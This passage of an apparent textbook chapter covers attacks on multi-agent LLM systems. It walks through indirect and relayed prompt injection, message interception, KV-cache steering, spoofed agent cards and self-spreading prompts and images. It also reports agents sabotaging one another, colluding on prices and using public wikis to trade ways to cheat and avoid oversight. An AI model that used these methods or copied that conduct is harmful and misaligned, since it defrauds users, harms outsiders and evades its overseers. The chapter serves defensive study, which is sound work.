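| | Addressed recipient? | Who can write it? | How long does it last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message | Yes | The sender, and whoever controls the software that carries it | Usually as long as the recipient keeps it |
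| Private memory | No: only its owner reads it | The owner and its memory software | Often across many sessions |
| Shared environment | No: anyone with access may read it | Anyone with write access, sometimes including strangers | Until someone changes or deletes it |

Suppose several agents edit a wiki and never message one another. They still form a multi-agent system, because each one's edits change what the others read. The wiki is shared environment because its pages have no addressed recipient, any of the agents can rewrite them, and the text stays until one of them does. A page that begins "For the agent checking steel prices" still has no addressed recipient, because the wiki shows it to everyone who opens it. For security, a recipient counts as addressed only if the software delivers the text to that recipient.

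Suppose the researcher sends the planner a summary of three chair suppliers, and the planner pastes it into a document that the whole office uses. The summary was a message and is now also part of the shared environment. Colleagues can edit it, and an agent that the company creates next month can read it. The document's history probably lists the planner as the author, because the planner pasted it in. The document no longer shows what the researcher and the suppliers contributed.

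Some components are both a message channel and part of the shared environment. A chat channel with a saved history, for example, carries messages to its present members, but an agent that joins later and reads the history is using it as shared environment. Yang and colleagues treat the transfer of a message and the spread of stored state as separate steps in an attack, because stored content can influence agents again after the original exchange has ended.

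### A poisoned page reaches the buyer

To carry out an indirect prompt injection through shared content, an attacker must be able to write somewhere an agent will read. For example, a fraudster could break into a chair supplier's website and add a notice to a product page, giving a new bank account for payments and instructing purchasing systems to update their records.

1. The researcher opens the page to find a price. The notice enters its context along with the rest of the page, and the researcher accepts it as genuine.
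2. The researcher reports to the planner that the chair costs 140 euros, that it is in stock and that the supplier has a new account number. The report leaves out the odd request to purchasing systems, which might have made a careful reader suspicious.
3. The planner passes the details to the clerk, who saves them in the order file. The number goes into the column for account numbers.
4. The next day the buyer opens the file and pays the fraudster. It has never seen the page or exchanged a message with the researcher.

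The number looks more trustworthy at each step. It starts as a claim on a stranger's website and has become a company record by the time the buyer reads it. A filter that searches the buyer's input for hidden commands would find none, because the file contains only a name, a price and a number. The injection took effect when the researcher read the page, and after that the system handled the wrong data as it would any other data. The notice might have worked even without an instruction, since an agent that believes the account has changed has a good reason to report it.

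Yang and colleagues point out that a chain of exchanges can be unsafe even when each exchange is valid on its own. This happens when a summary, a stored record or a delegated task leaves out where information came from or what it was for, and a later decision depends on knowing that. Here the buyer needed to know that the number came from a web page, but nothing in the file showed this.

### Why deleting the page does not remove its influence

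If the supplier discovers the break-in and restores its page, the researcher will read the correct text from then on, but the order file will still list the fraudster's account.

Deleting the poisoned page doesn't remove what agents have already derived from it. In this case, that includes the researcher's report, the planner's record of the conversation, the line in the order file, any notes in private memory and the payment. To clean up, the company first has to identify everything derived from the page, which requires provenance, a record of where each piece of information came from. An order line with only a supplier, a price and an account number doesn't include that record.

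The file can also spread the false information again. If the planner asks next month which account the supplier uses, the clerk will answer from the file. The planner may see that the answer matches its own record of the researcher's report and take this as confirmation, even though both come from the same false notice.

Restoring an old copy of the file would remove the false line, but also every legitimate order the clerk has added since. Correcting the line by hand keeps those orders, but somebody has to know which line is wrong, and the correction doesn't recover the money. According to Yang and colleagues, how a system stores its state determines whether anyone can later trace, revoke or repair what agents have derived from a bad input. Storage here includes who can access the state, how long it lasts and whether agents copy or inherit it.

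Persistence also gives one planted sentence many chances to work. If agents act on a poisoned entry with probability $p$ each time they read it, and the readings are independent, the probability that they act on it at least once in $n$ readings is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n.$$

With $p = 0.05$ and $n = 20$, this is about 64 per cent. The true figure is probably lower for a single agent, since a model that ignores an entry once will often ignore it again. But many different agents may read a shared file, and the attacker needs only one of them to follow the entry.

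### How well agents notice false information

Attacks through planted text work on models from more than one company. *互联网最古老的恐惧，被AI复活了* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet GeekPark (极客公园), cites tests in which an attack called AgentWorm succeeded 63 per cent of the time across five underlying models. The article does not define success.

Anthropic ran an experiment on falsehoods that contained no hidden instructions. A listener agent made ten to fifteen decisions about a world it could not observe, such as which of two routes to take. It relied on reports from four scripted scouts, each describing part of the situation. One scout lied at a fixed rate about things that mattered to the decision. The reports overlapped, so the liar would eventually contradict an honest scout. Anthropic did not warn the listener that any source might be unreliable.

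As the liar lied more often, Claude Mythos 5's accuracy on routes stayed near 85 per cent, while the accuracy of Anthropic's Sonnet models fell to 62 per cent. Anthropic also compared the models with two simple policies, accepting every report and excluding the liar once contradictions exposed it. Newer models came closer to the second policy.

The purchasing team has a harder problem than the listener. The listener always knew which scout had made a report and could learn to discount a particular scout, while the order file does not show who supplied the account number. In the experiment, honest sources were also certain to contradict the liar, whereas a supplier's bank account may appear on only one page, leaving even a very sceptical agent with nothing to compare it with.

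### Harm without an attacker

Honest agents can also damage a shared environment. Anthropic asked a group of agents to get jobs through a queue with limited capacity. With no other means of coordinating, they set up background programs that asked for a slot 30 times a second. In one run, the system accepted only 117 of their 2.4 million requests, or about one in 20,000. An outside attacker who flooded the queue would have caused the same loss of availability. Each agent could improve its own chances by asking more often than the others, but the queue became nearly useless once they all did.

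Agents built on the same model are especially prone to this because they tend to make the same choice at the same time. When 30 of them started work together on a computer game, 18 created a branch (a separate working copy of the code) with the same name. In larger versions of that experiment, groups of 80 agents worked on one shared codebase for 12 hours. Agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 proposed 876 changes and those running Opus 4.6 proposed 980, but they merged few of them and often abandoned changes that conflicted. Agents running Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only the Sonnet 5 agents both shared files and merged most of their work.

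Anthropic based another experiment on behaviour it had seen in real use. Three copies of one model each had to rewrite the same Python program, which ran on a shared machine. One had to use Rust, another Go and the third TypeScript. None of them knew about the others at the start. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes per model.

With every model, the agents soon assumed that someone was deliberately obstructing them and began to sabotage one another. They disabled each other's accounts, ran scripts that repeatedly shut down rival programs, and planted malicious code disguised as another agent's work. Some episodes ended when one agent locked the others out or when all but one gave up. In others, the agents worked out that they had conflicting instructions and agreed to a truce. They often did this through the shared machine, by leaving explanations and apologies in files or in the notes attached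 to code changes.

Mythos 5 agents reached a truce in 98 per cent of episodes, whereas most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Some of the Mythos 5 truces came only after one agent had locked the others out and later reversed it. In several episodes, the agents held a contest to see which version of the program ran best. In one, the Rust agent looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust. The agents that lost these contests then gave up the tasks their users had set, which was a poor result for those users despite the truce.

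Anthropic gave the agents goals that could not all succeed, so these figures measure how the models handle a conflict, not how often one would arise. The agents also had enough control over the shared machine to disable one another's accounts. Letting each agent change only its own files would probably have prevented most of the sabotage, though not the disagreement over which language to use. Anthropic expects agents in the outside world to behave less uniformly, because they will have different histories and will not all be Claude models.

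In a simulated market, the agents harmed people outside their group. Three to eight seller agents with the same wholesale costs each tried to maximise their own profit. With a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public board of listings. This is stigmergy, with prices as the traces. The sellers exchanged no messages that an inspector could check for signs of a cartel.

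*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) examined everyday tasks in which several people share a resource, such as a computing budget, a codebase or the money for a group food order. It tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba with simulated users in four settings. In all four, the group did worse when each user had their own agent than when one agent served everyone. Some agents overrode other users' requests or made unsupported claims about other people, and some teams stalled as they grew.

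One remedy was a rule in the environment itself that blocked agents from placing a food order until they had read their messages. This rescued more of the failed orders than running the task again did. It is a small example of the mediation that Weyns, Omicini and Odell recommended, since the ordering system enforced the rule and no agent had to remember it.

### A public wiki as a message board

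In 2026, OpenAI's agents used a stranger's website as their shared environment. *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (Seetharaman and Satter, 2026), published by Reuters, reports that agents made more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki, a German-language wiki for programmers, and turned it into a bulletin board. The activity began in May, and researchers including Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, found it in late August. The posters referred to themselves and each other as agents, and about half had chosen names that suggested a link to OpenAI.

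*OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) describes the agents as working on a test of web research. They exchanged thousands of messages over several weeks to help one another with it, and some of the posts concerned ways to cheat or avoid oversight. The day after the first report, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used wiki sites as improvised message boards (Reuters, *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*, 2026). Investigators then found traces of the agents on more than ten other sites (Satter and Seetharaman, *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*, 2026). Many of the investigators found these traces by searching for usernames and strings of data that matched those on the German wiki.

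The agents wrote to each other on the wiki as if they were sending messages, but it was a shared environment that anyone could read and edit. A stranger could have posted a false answer under a similar name, and the agents would have had little way to tell it from another agent's. Agents unconnected to the test are also at risk. 极客公园 points out that any agent searching the web for technical material might open such a page and treat its text as an instruction.

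These agents became a multi-agent system once they were reading one another's posts, whether or not anybody had designed one. An operator who counted only the channels it had built would have mistaken them for separate programs working on separate questions. An agent's test score also no longer measured only what that agent could do.

DseWiki's operator, who was not involved, spent hours removing the posts. Helmut Leitner, who hosts the site, told Satter and Seetharaman that OpenAI had not been in touch. He held "the people and organizations behind" the agents responsible, not the software.

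## Messages between agents

Unlike a post on DseWiki, a message goes to a chosen recipient. It can have up to five parts:

$$m = (\text{sender}, \text{recipient}, \text{content}, \text{purpose}, \text{authority}).$$

When the researcher reports a chair's price to the planner, the message's content is "140 euros, in stock" and its purpose is to compare suppliers for one order of forty chairs. Authority is what entitles the sender to give the recipient instructions. A price report needs no authority, but when the planner tells the buyer to pay, the buyer needs a reason to believe that the planner is allowed to order a payment of that size.

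Purpose and authority are easy to leave out because a person who reads the whole conversation can usually guess them. Yang and colleagues note that security also depends on the order in which messages arrive. If the buyer receives "cancel the order" before "place the order", it buys forty chairs that the company no longer wants.

### Message types with a fixed meaning

KQML, the language that Ferber's book covers, came out of a research programme that the American defence agency DARPA funded in the early 1990s. Each message has a label for its type, called a performative, such as *tell*, *ask-one* or *achieve*. Other fields give the sender, the receiver, the content and the vocabulary of the content. FIPA-ACL, which the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents introduced in 1997, has a similar layout but defines each message type in formal logic.

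Write $B_i\varphi$ for "agent $i$ believes $\varphi$". In slightly simplified form, agent $i$ may *inform* agent $j$ of $\varphi$ only if

$$B_i\varphi \;\wedge\; \neg B_i\,(B_j\varphi \vee B_j\neg\varphi),$$

so $i$ must believe the statement and must not think that $j$ already has a view on it. The intended effect is that $j$ comes to believe $\varphi$. The intended effect of a *request* is that $j$ carries out an action. "The supplier has a new account number" is therefore an *inform*, while "change the number in the order file" is a *request*. The clerk's designer could write a simple rule that accepts the first type from the researcher and rejects the second.

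In 1998, the computer scientist Munindar Singh objected that outsiders cannot check what a program believes, so they cannot tell whether it has obeyed the rule for *inform*. An agent can lie in a correctly formed message. Neither language has a field for authority, so the recipient of a *request* still has to decide whether to grant it.

In free text, statements and requests can be hard to tell apart. "The supplier has moved banks, so the order file needs the new number" is grammatically a statement, but a helpful language model would probably treat it as a request to update the file.

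### What MCP and A2A standardise

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to tools and data, and Agent2Agent (A2A) connects agents to one another. *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026) divides an MCP deployment into three parts: the host, which is the AI application; a client inside the host that passes on tool calls; and a server that carries them out. For example, an MCP server could give an agent access to the purchasing team's order file through a tool called "add order". The host receives only the server's structured reply. By default, it puts that reply into the model's context as trusted input, according to *TrustShiftProbe* (2026).

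The current MCP specification, the fifth, is dated 28 July 2026. It tightens authorisation and makes the protocol's core stateless, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). In a stateless protocol, a server does not have to remember a client's earlier requests. The project's blog, Model Context Protocol (2026), describes an official extension that lets servers supply interactive screens. A click on one goes through the same consent and audit steps as an ordinary tool call.

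Dhamsania (2026), in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*, traces five stages of authentication rules through the official change logs, so Syed's June 2026 claim that the MCP specification had no binding security requirements seems too strong. But Dhamsania also warns that older servers may still follow outdated rules. Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, argues that the July revision moves enforcement from the protocol to the people who build and run each endpoint.

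*A2ABreak* (2026) analysed version 1.0.0 of the A2A specification in September 2026. In A2A, each agent publishes an Agent Card that describes what it can do, and hides its memory and reasoning from other agents. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) notes that A2A messages express intentions, such as asking another agent to postpone its requests, but that the specification does not define how agents negotiate, settle conflicts or reach consensus.

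| | MCP | A2A |
|---|---|---|
| Connects | An agent to tools and data | Agents to one another |
| Version | 28 July 2026 | 1.0.0, as analysed in September 2026 |
| Standardises | Tool calls, replies and authorisation | Agent Cards and the exchange of tasks |
| Leaves open | Whether a reply is true or contains an injected instruction | How agents negotiate, and what a remote agent does with the data it receives |

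An attacker can follow every rule of a protocol and still do harm. *A2ABreak* identified 11 weaknesses of this kind in the A2A protocol, according to *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer* (2026). The analysis covered only the specification, not particular agents, so it does not measure how many working systems are exposed.

### Authentic, true and authorised

The recipient of a message needs to know whether the named sender sent it, whether the content is true, and whether to carry out any request it contains. A recipient can easily mistake a good answer to one of these questions for an answer to all three.

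| Question | What could settle it | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Did the researcher send this? | A digital signature | Someone may have deceived the researcher |
| Is the content true? | An independent source | A true statement does not entitle its sender to give orders |
| Should the planner act on it? | A rule about who may instruct whom to do what | An authorised order can rest on false information |

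A digital signature is a number that the sender computes from the message and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed that exact message.

Suppose every agent in the purchasing team signs its messages. A supplier adds a sentence to its product page saying that stock is short and purchasing teams must pay a 30 per cent deposit today. Nobody has tampered with the researcher, and it copies the sentence into its report because a deposit affects the price. It signs the report and sends it to the planner, which finds the signature valid. The planner then sends the buyer a signed message telling it to pay the deposit.

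Both signatures are valid, since each agent wrote what it signed and nobody altered the text. But the planner had no evidence that stock was short, and the researcher's role is to report prices, not to order payments. The buyer has received a supplier's demand signed by two other agents, although nobody at the company authorized suppliers to give its agents orders.

Whether one agent may instruct another depends on the sender, the recipient, the action and the task. This can be written as a relation $\text{may}(i, j, a, k)$, which holds if agent $i$ may tell agent $j$ to take action $a$ for task $k$. For example, the planner may tell the buyer to pay for chairs that an employee has ordered, but not to pay for something no one requested. Of these four, a valid signature establishes only the sender, $i$.

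MCP servers are vulnerable to the same confusion. Syed observes that a server assumes the details of a tool call come from an authorised host that has vetted its inputs. The host may well be authorised, but a language model chose the details, and anything the model had just read could have influenced them.

### Injections that honest agents pass on

The deposit demand is a relayed injection, in which an honest agent reads the attacker's text and passes its substance to another agent in a message. A message filter might catch the sentence if the researcher quotes it, but is unlikely to if the researcher paraphrases it. The attacker does not need to break a protocol rule. *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer* describes work by Kim and colleagues in which an outside agent induced an internal MCP tool to perform sensitive operations through the meaning of its messages alone. Injected text can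 also spread over many hops if each recipient passes it on.

*From Monoliths to Swarms* (Malla and Siby, 2026) gives two reasons why a team of agents may handle relayed text worse than one agent would. Each agent summarises what it receives and can drop a condition such as "only from approved suppliers". Each agent also sees only part of the job. An agent that fills in a login form may not know which website the user named, so it can't tell that it is on the wrong one.

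To test the effect of dividing the work, Malla and Siby gave a single web-browsing agent and a team of agents the same task, model, tools and browser. The attacker controlled only the content of web pages, and every agent was honest. In one of their attacks, Telephone Loop, a page first requests ordinary-looking information and gets the agents to reveal their roles. The attacker then uses those roles to write content that leads the agents to hand the task back and forth until the system fails to complete it.

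Telephone Loop had no effect on the single agent, which had no other agent to hand the task to. The attack succeeded in an average of 80 per cent of attempts against teams running Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and none of these teams detected it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted the attack and detected it 92 per cent of the time.

Adding defensive instructions to the agents' prompts cut the attack's success rate from 100 to 8 per cent for one model, but helped the others only modestly. Even with these instructions, none of the three vulnerable models detected more than 33 per cent of attacks, so an operator who counted only the alarms would have missed most of the attempts. The model whose rate fell to 8 per cent must therefore have escaped the loop in many runs without recognising an attack.

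### Interception and rewriting

An attacker who controls the path between two agents can change their messages without deceiving the sender. *Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks* (He et al., 2025) describes one such attack, called Agent-in-the-Middle, in which the attacker intercepts the messages going to one agent without compromising any agent. The attacker uses a language model to read each message and write a replacement that fits the conversation. The model also judges how well its earlier attempts worked and adjusts the next one.

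The replacement message has to fit the sending agent's role. If a report from the researcher contained instructions about server passwords, the planner might well ignore it. A price 15 per cent too high, or a note that the cheapest supplier is out of stock, would look normal and could still determine which supplier gets the order.

An attacker in this position can also read, drop or repeat messages, as can anyone who controls the message router. For example, delivering last week's approval again could cause a second payment. Signatures let the recipient detect a rewritten message, but not a missing one, and not the repeated approval, because its signature is genuine.

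Encrypting the connections between servers protects messages from someone listening on the network, but not from an attacker who has taken over routing software that handles the messages unencrypted.

### False advertisements of skill

Attackers can exploit how an agent chooses unfamiliar agents or servers to send tasks to. According to *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (2026), MCP clients find servers by reading their names and descriptions, without cryptographic evidence of who runs them, so an attacker can register a malicious server under a name similar to a well-known server's. The paper finds a similar weakness in the Agent Network Protocol, another standard for connecting agents, where agents declare their own skills. A malicious agent can attract tasks by claiming a valuable skill it lacks or copying the identity of a reputable agent.

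Suppose the planner wants an outside agent to check whether a chair supplier is close to bankruptcy, and several offer this service. If the planner picks the one whose card best matches the task, its choice is

$$i^* = \arg\max_i \; \text{fit}(\text{task}, \text{card}_i).$$

Each agent's owner writes its card, so an attacker can make an agent look like a better match for the task without offering a better service. If the planner chooses that agent, the attacker learns which supplier the company is considering and can return any verdict on it. A2A agents don't expose their internal workings, so the planner can't see whether the agent checked the supplier's accounts before answering.

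Verifying who published a card would stop impersonation, but a properly identified company can still exaggerate its agent's skills. The planner's model also has to read the card to make its choice, so an attacker can put an injection in the card and could compromise the planner even if it doesn't choose that agent.

### Attacks on internal states

In some experimental systems, agents exchange the model's internal numbers instead of text. As a language model reads, each layer computes two vectors for every token, a key and a value, which the software saves in the KV cache. If one agent passes its cache to another, the second can continue as if it had read the text itself. This saves the work of writing out text and may preserve details that a written summary would lose, but filters and human inspectors have no message to read.

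Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Out of Sight, Not Out of Mind*, attacked a team of four agents (a planner, a critic, a refiner and a judger) that communicated in this way. All four used the small open-weight model Qwen3-4B. The researchers ran each problem once normally and once with a text-based attack on one of the agents. They kept the problems that the team solved in the normal run and failed under attack. For each of these, they subtracted the normal internal state from the attacked one at the same point in the process:

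$$\delta_i = z_i^{\text{attacked}} - z_i^{\text{normal}}.$$

From these differences they estimated a single direction $d$ associated with failure. They then ran the team without any malicious text and altered one internal state as it worked:

$$z \leftarrow z + \alpha d,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. They altered either an agent's own state or the cache that it passed to the next agent. The figures below are the percentages of problems that the team answered correctly when the researchers used an optimisation method to find $d$.

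| Problems | No attack | Text attack on the planner | Planner's own state altered | Cache from planner to critic altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic | 87.0 | 21.3 | 29.2 | 13.3 |
| Multiple-choice science | 91.0 | 28.8 | 41.8 | 0.0 |
| Programming | 60.4 | 7.3 | 4.3 | 11.0 |

The attack on the cache did about as much damage as the text attack, or more, even though no agent received malicious text. The score in the science row is zero, whereas guessing among the four options would score about 25 per cent, so the altered cache probably pushed the team towards wrong answers rather than just confusing it.

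Altering a cache was usually more effective than altering an agent's own state. The difference was clearest when the researchers found $d$ with a simpler method, principal component analysis. On the arithmetic problems, accuracy stayed between 69 and 87 per cent when they altered an agent's own state, but fell to between 43 and 50 per cent when they altered a cache. The programming row is an exception to the pattern.

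These figures somewhat overstate the threat. Wang and colleagues tried different layers and strengths and reported the most damaging setting that still produced well-formed output. Their attacker also needs saved internal states from earlier runs and the ability to change new ones, which would usually require controlling the servers or the software that handles the caches. The researchers measured only wrong answers, so the experiment does not show whether the technique could steal data or misuse a tool.

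### Do agents trust their peers more than outsiders?

Warnings about multi-agent systems often assume that an agent will believe another agent when it would doubt a web page. Malla and Siby list this as a possible weakness of teams. They say agents are easily influenced by peers, which "might" lead them to trust a peer's message more than the same message from outside. Their experiments don't isolate this effect. A team could also do worse than a single agent because each member sees only part of the job.

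In October 2026, a disclosure of flaws in MCP servers brought the idea into the news. Syed Anas Mohiuddin, the independent researcher who wrote the June document under the surname Syed, had reported the flaws. *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists five organisations that had fixed the same type of error: Google, JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, the French government's digital directorate and the Indonesian city of Tangerang.

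The error is server-side request forgery. An agent gives an MCP server a web address, and the server fetches it without checking where it leads. Anyone who influences the agent can make the server contact internal systems that outsiders can't reach. Google's server did not properly control redirects, according to NIST's *CVE-2026-14540 Detail*, the US government's record of the flaw. JPMorgan's server had two tools for fetching content, and only one checked addresses against an approved list.

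Mohiuddin had predicted in May that teams with no shared code would make this mistake independently. The JPMorgan case fits this well, because the bank had adapted its server from an Amazon project that never fetched addresses supplied by the caller. The five fixes show that the mistake recurs, but they don't show how common it is.

In *ИИ-агенты научились заражать друг друга командами через доверительные связи MCP*, an article on the Russian security site SecurityLab, Antipov (2026) presents the disclosure as evidence that agents can infect one another through trusted connections. Antipov writes that a recipient may check a request from a trusted internal component less strictly than outside input. Antipov does not measure how often this happens.

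*Protocol Pivoting* (May 2026) defines an attack that enters through one protocol, exploits the trust between protocols, and gains abilities available only through another. In the steps described in the June document, an injected instruction first reaches an agent that uses MCP and causes it to call a tool on an internal service. The agent then delegates a task through A2A to a second agent, which inherits the first agent's trust. Finally, the second agent negotiates with an outside service under the first agent's identity.

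Syed presents this as a pattern that needs further analysis. The document also describes an automated scanner for flaws in MCP servers. Syed tried it only on purpose-built test servers and left validation on working systems for later.

The October fixes therefore show only that programmers at several organisations wrote servers that accepted any address an agent supplied, which is a narrower problem than the headlines suggest. This misplaced trust is in ordinary code and would exist even if every language model were equally suspicious of colleagues and strangers. *TrustShiftProbe* suggests that trust could also build up in the model itself, because a long record of harmless replies from a server could make a later malicious one more convincing. The paper calls this mechanism plausible, but it concerns familiarity over time, not whether the sender is a colleague.

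A direct test would give the same agent the same sentence during the same task and change only the stated source. The result would be

$$\Delta = P(\text{obeys} \mid \text{from a peer}) - P(\text{obeys} \mid \text{from a web page}).$$

A positive $\Delta$ is not always a fault. The buyer should obey the planner more readily than a web page, since the planner is there to give it orders. The worrying case is a large $\Delta$ for instructions that the peer has no authority to give, such as a demand for payment from the researcher. Until a designer has measured this for the model in use, it is safer to follow Antipov's advice and treat other agents' messages as untrusted input. (Acting on a bad message may also lead the recipient to misuse its own permissions.)

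### Leaks that do not show in the final answer

Messages can also expose information without any attacker, as when the researcher typed the price limit into a supplier's form. Checking only the final answer may not reveal such a leak. Suppose an employee tells the planner that they need a chair with extra support after a back operation. The planner forwards the whole request to the researcher, which includes it in an enquiry to a supplier's sales agent. The planner then shows the employee three suitable chairs, with no mention of the operation. The medical detail is now in the researcher's context and the message logs, and another company has it.

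AgentLeak, a 2026 benchmark for privacy in multi-agent systems, checks both the messages between agents and the final answers for private data. It found leaks more often in the messages.

Let $O$ be the event that private data appears in the final answer, and $I$ the event that it leaks through an internal channel. The share of tasks with any leak is

$$P(O \cup I) = P(O) + P(I) - P(O \cap I),$$

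but an audit of final answers finds only $P(O)$. If, for example, 10 per cent of tasks leaked in the answer, 40 per cent leaked internally and 8 per cent did both, the true total would be 42 per cent and the audit would report 10.

Dividing a job among agents can expose more private data overall even as the final answer reveals less. The agent that writes the answer may have received only a summary without private details, while several other agents have copies of the original. Whether a copy does any harm depends on who can read it. A copy held by a research agent may be a minor concern if that agent runs on the company's own servers under the same privacy rules as the planner.

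An outside agent poses a more serious risk. *A2ABreak* points out that a client cannot check what a remote A2A agent does with the data it receives, because the agent's workings are hidden. If the supplier's sales agent replies that it has deleted the employee's medical details, the company cannot confirm it.

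## How attacks spread and sway group decisions

When a supplier's sales agent misleads the planner, the damage depends partly on which other agents the planner can reach. The attacker may get agents to pass on a harmful instruction, so the compromise spreads from one agent to several. Or it may argue for a false conclusion until the group accepts it, without compromising any agent.

### Star, chain and mesh

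In a star, a central agent exchanges messages with all the others, which cannot write to each other. The purchasing team is a star with the planner at the centre. In a chain, the agents form a line and each can write only to its neighbours. In a full mesh, every agent can write to every other.

A directed link lets one agent send messages to another, so a two-way conversation needs two links.

| Topology | Directed links among $n$ agents | Links among five agents | Most steps between two of the five |
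|---|---|---|---|
| Star | $2(n-1)$ | 8 | 2 |
| Two-way chain | $2(n-1)$ | 8 | 4 |
| Full mesh | $n(n-1)$ | 20 | 1 |

The number of links is a poor measure of risk. The star and the chain both have eight links, but an attacker at the centre of the star can write to everyone directly, while an attacker at one end of the chain has to get its text past three agents to reach the other end. A mesh gives an attack more routes, but it also lets an honest agent warn all the others directly. In a star, a compromised central agent could withhold the warning.

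The danger of a link also depends on where it leads. One link to the buyer, which can spend money, may be more dangerous than ten links between agents that can only read web pages. Some influence, such as the clerk's influence on payments through the order file, needs no link.

### When an infection grows

A simple model from epidemiology describes how an attack spreads in its early stages. Suppose each compromised agent reaches $k$ agents that are still clean, and each of those succumbs with probability $p$. On average, each compromised agent then compromises $kp$ others, and the expected number of new cases after $g$ steps is

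$$(kp)^g.$$

If each agent has $k = 4$ contacts and $p = 0.3$, the growth factor is $4 \times 0.3 = 1.2$, and the tenth step produces about six new cases on average. With three contacts instead of four, the factor falls to $3 \times 0.3 = 0.9$ and the infection dies out.

These are averages, and a single outbreak depends heavily on luck. With $k = 4$ and $p = 0.3$, the first agent fails to infect any of its four peers with probability $0.7^4 = 0.24$. The infection has about a 60 per cent chance of eventually dying out, even though the growth factor is above 1. One test in which an attack died out is therefore weak evidence that a system is safe.

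Topology affects $k$. An infection that starts at one end of a chain can reach only one new agent at each step, so with $p = 0.3$ it reaches the other end of a five-agent chain with probability $0.3^4$, or 0.8 per cent. A five-agent star has the same number of links, but an infection spreads from one outer agent through the centre to another given outer agent with probability $0.3^2$, or 9 per cent.

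The model stops working once clean agents become scarce, because $k$ then falls. In a team of four, that happens almost immediately.

### Infectious images and prompts

*Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) simulated agents that could read text and images. In each round, the simulation paired the agents at random. One agent in each pair chose an image from its album of recent pictures and sent it with a question to the other, which answered and saved the image. The researchers had altered one image so that agents tended to choose it and the model produced harmful text in response to it.

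Let $c$ be the share of agents that carry the image, $\beta$ the chance that a carrier infects a clean partner when it asks a question, and $\gamma$ the chance that a carrier recovers in a given round. Then

$$\frac{dc}{dt} = \frac{\beta c(1-c)}{2} - \gamma c.$$

The division by two is there because only half of the agents ask questions in any round. If $\beta \le 2\gamma$, the infection dies out. Otherwise, the share of carriers settles at $1 - 2\gamma/\beta$. The threshold is the same as before. A carrier stays infectious for $1/\gamma$ rounds on average and asks questions in half of them, so $k = 1/(2\gamma)$ and $p = \beta$. With $\beta = 0.8$ and $\gamma = 0.1$, for example, the growth factor is 4 and three quarters of the agents end up as carriers.

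In the largest simulation, the image spread to almost all of a million agents in 27 to 31 rounds. The paper's abstract describes infection from a single agent, but this run began with the image in 1,024 albums to reduce computation. By the paper's equation, starting from one agent would add only about 14 rounds if every contact succeeded and no agent recovered.

Agents recovered when their albums filled up and discarded the oldest image. Discarding images sooner slowed the attack but did not stop it. In one version, 90 per cent of agents were misbehaving by about round 17 when albums held ten images, and by about round 23 when they held two.

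An ordinary written injection infected no agents in these simulations. Later that year, *Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) got text to spread by including an instruction to copy it into the next message. The text was tested on groups of 10 to 50 GPT-4o agents that talked in random pairs. The number of infected agents rose quickly, then levelled off as clean ones ran out. The text took 4.7 turns to infect every agent in a group of 10 and about 11 turns in a group of 50.

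But this happened only when the text also manipulated the agents' memory software, which rated each memory's importance and retrieved the highest-scoring ones. Without that manipulation, the infection soon died out.

Lee and Tiwari also tested agents that worked in sequence. The attack succeeded about 20 per cent less often when each agent saw only part of the earlier conversation, because one agent that failed to pass on the attack text could stop the attack from spreading. When all the agents saw the full history, later ones could still read the original text. GPT-4o was better than the older GPT-3.5 at recognising the attack, but once compromised, it copied the text and carried out its instructions more accurately.

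### Mind viruses

*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, August 2026, preprint) studies ideas and goals that spread because the agents that adopt them persuade others to do the same. To find texts that spread well, the researchers had a language model write candidates, tested them on agents, and had the model revise the most successful ones over several rounds.

In one experiment, six agents worked on a shared software project. One had instructions to spread an ideology and could only send direct messages. Another agent counted as infected if its final memory file clearly advocated that ideology. A text about AI supremacy over humans spread among agents running DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running GPT-5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5 or Claude Sonnet 4.6. Less harmful ideas spread more easily. In one run, Haiku agents began advocating for whales and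 writing software to translate their calls.

Far fewer agents adopted the ideologies when the infected agent could write to only one teammate, who could write to the rest. The texts often persuaded the first agent but then did not spread further.

A second experiment tested longer chains. An infected agent met a clean one, and each had ten turns to act or send messages. The software then erased their conversation, leaving only their files, and any newly infected agents went on to meet clean ones. The texts in this experiment contained instructions ranging from advertising a cryptocurrency to deleting a user's files. How well a text spread depended heavily on where an agent had saved it.

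| Where the infected agent had saved the text | Chance of infecting the next agent, $p$ | Contacts needed for growth, $1/p$ |
|---|---|---|
| In a file that the software loads into its standing instructions | 55% | 1.8 |
| In another file | 17% | 5.9 |

The last column follows from the epidemic model, since $kp$ exceeds 1 only when $k$ exceeds $1/p$. Most failures in the second row happened because the agent started up, largely ignored the file and never tried to pass the text on.

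Some models resisted better than others. GPT-5.4 had rejected the text about AI supremacy, but was about as susceptible to the action texts as Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 4.6 resisted completely, and even Sonnet agents that started with the text in their instructions deleted it and warned their partners. Agents with a task were less likely to spread the texts, mainly because the work distracted them.

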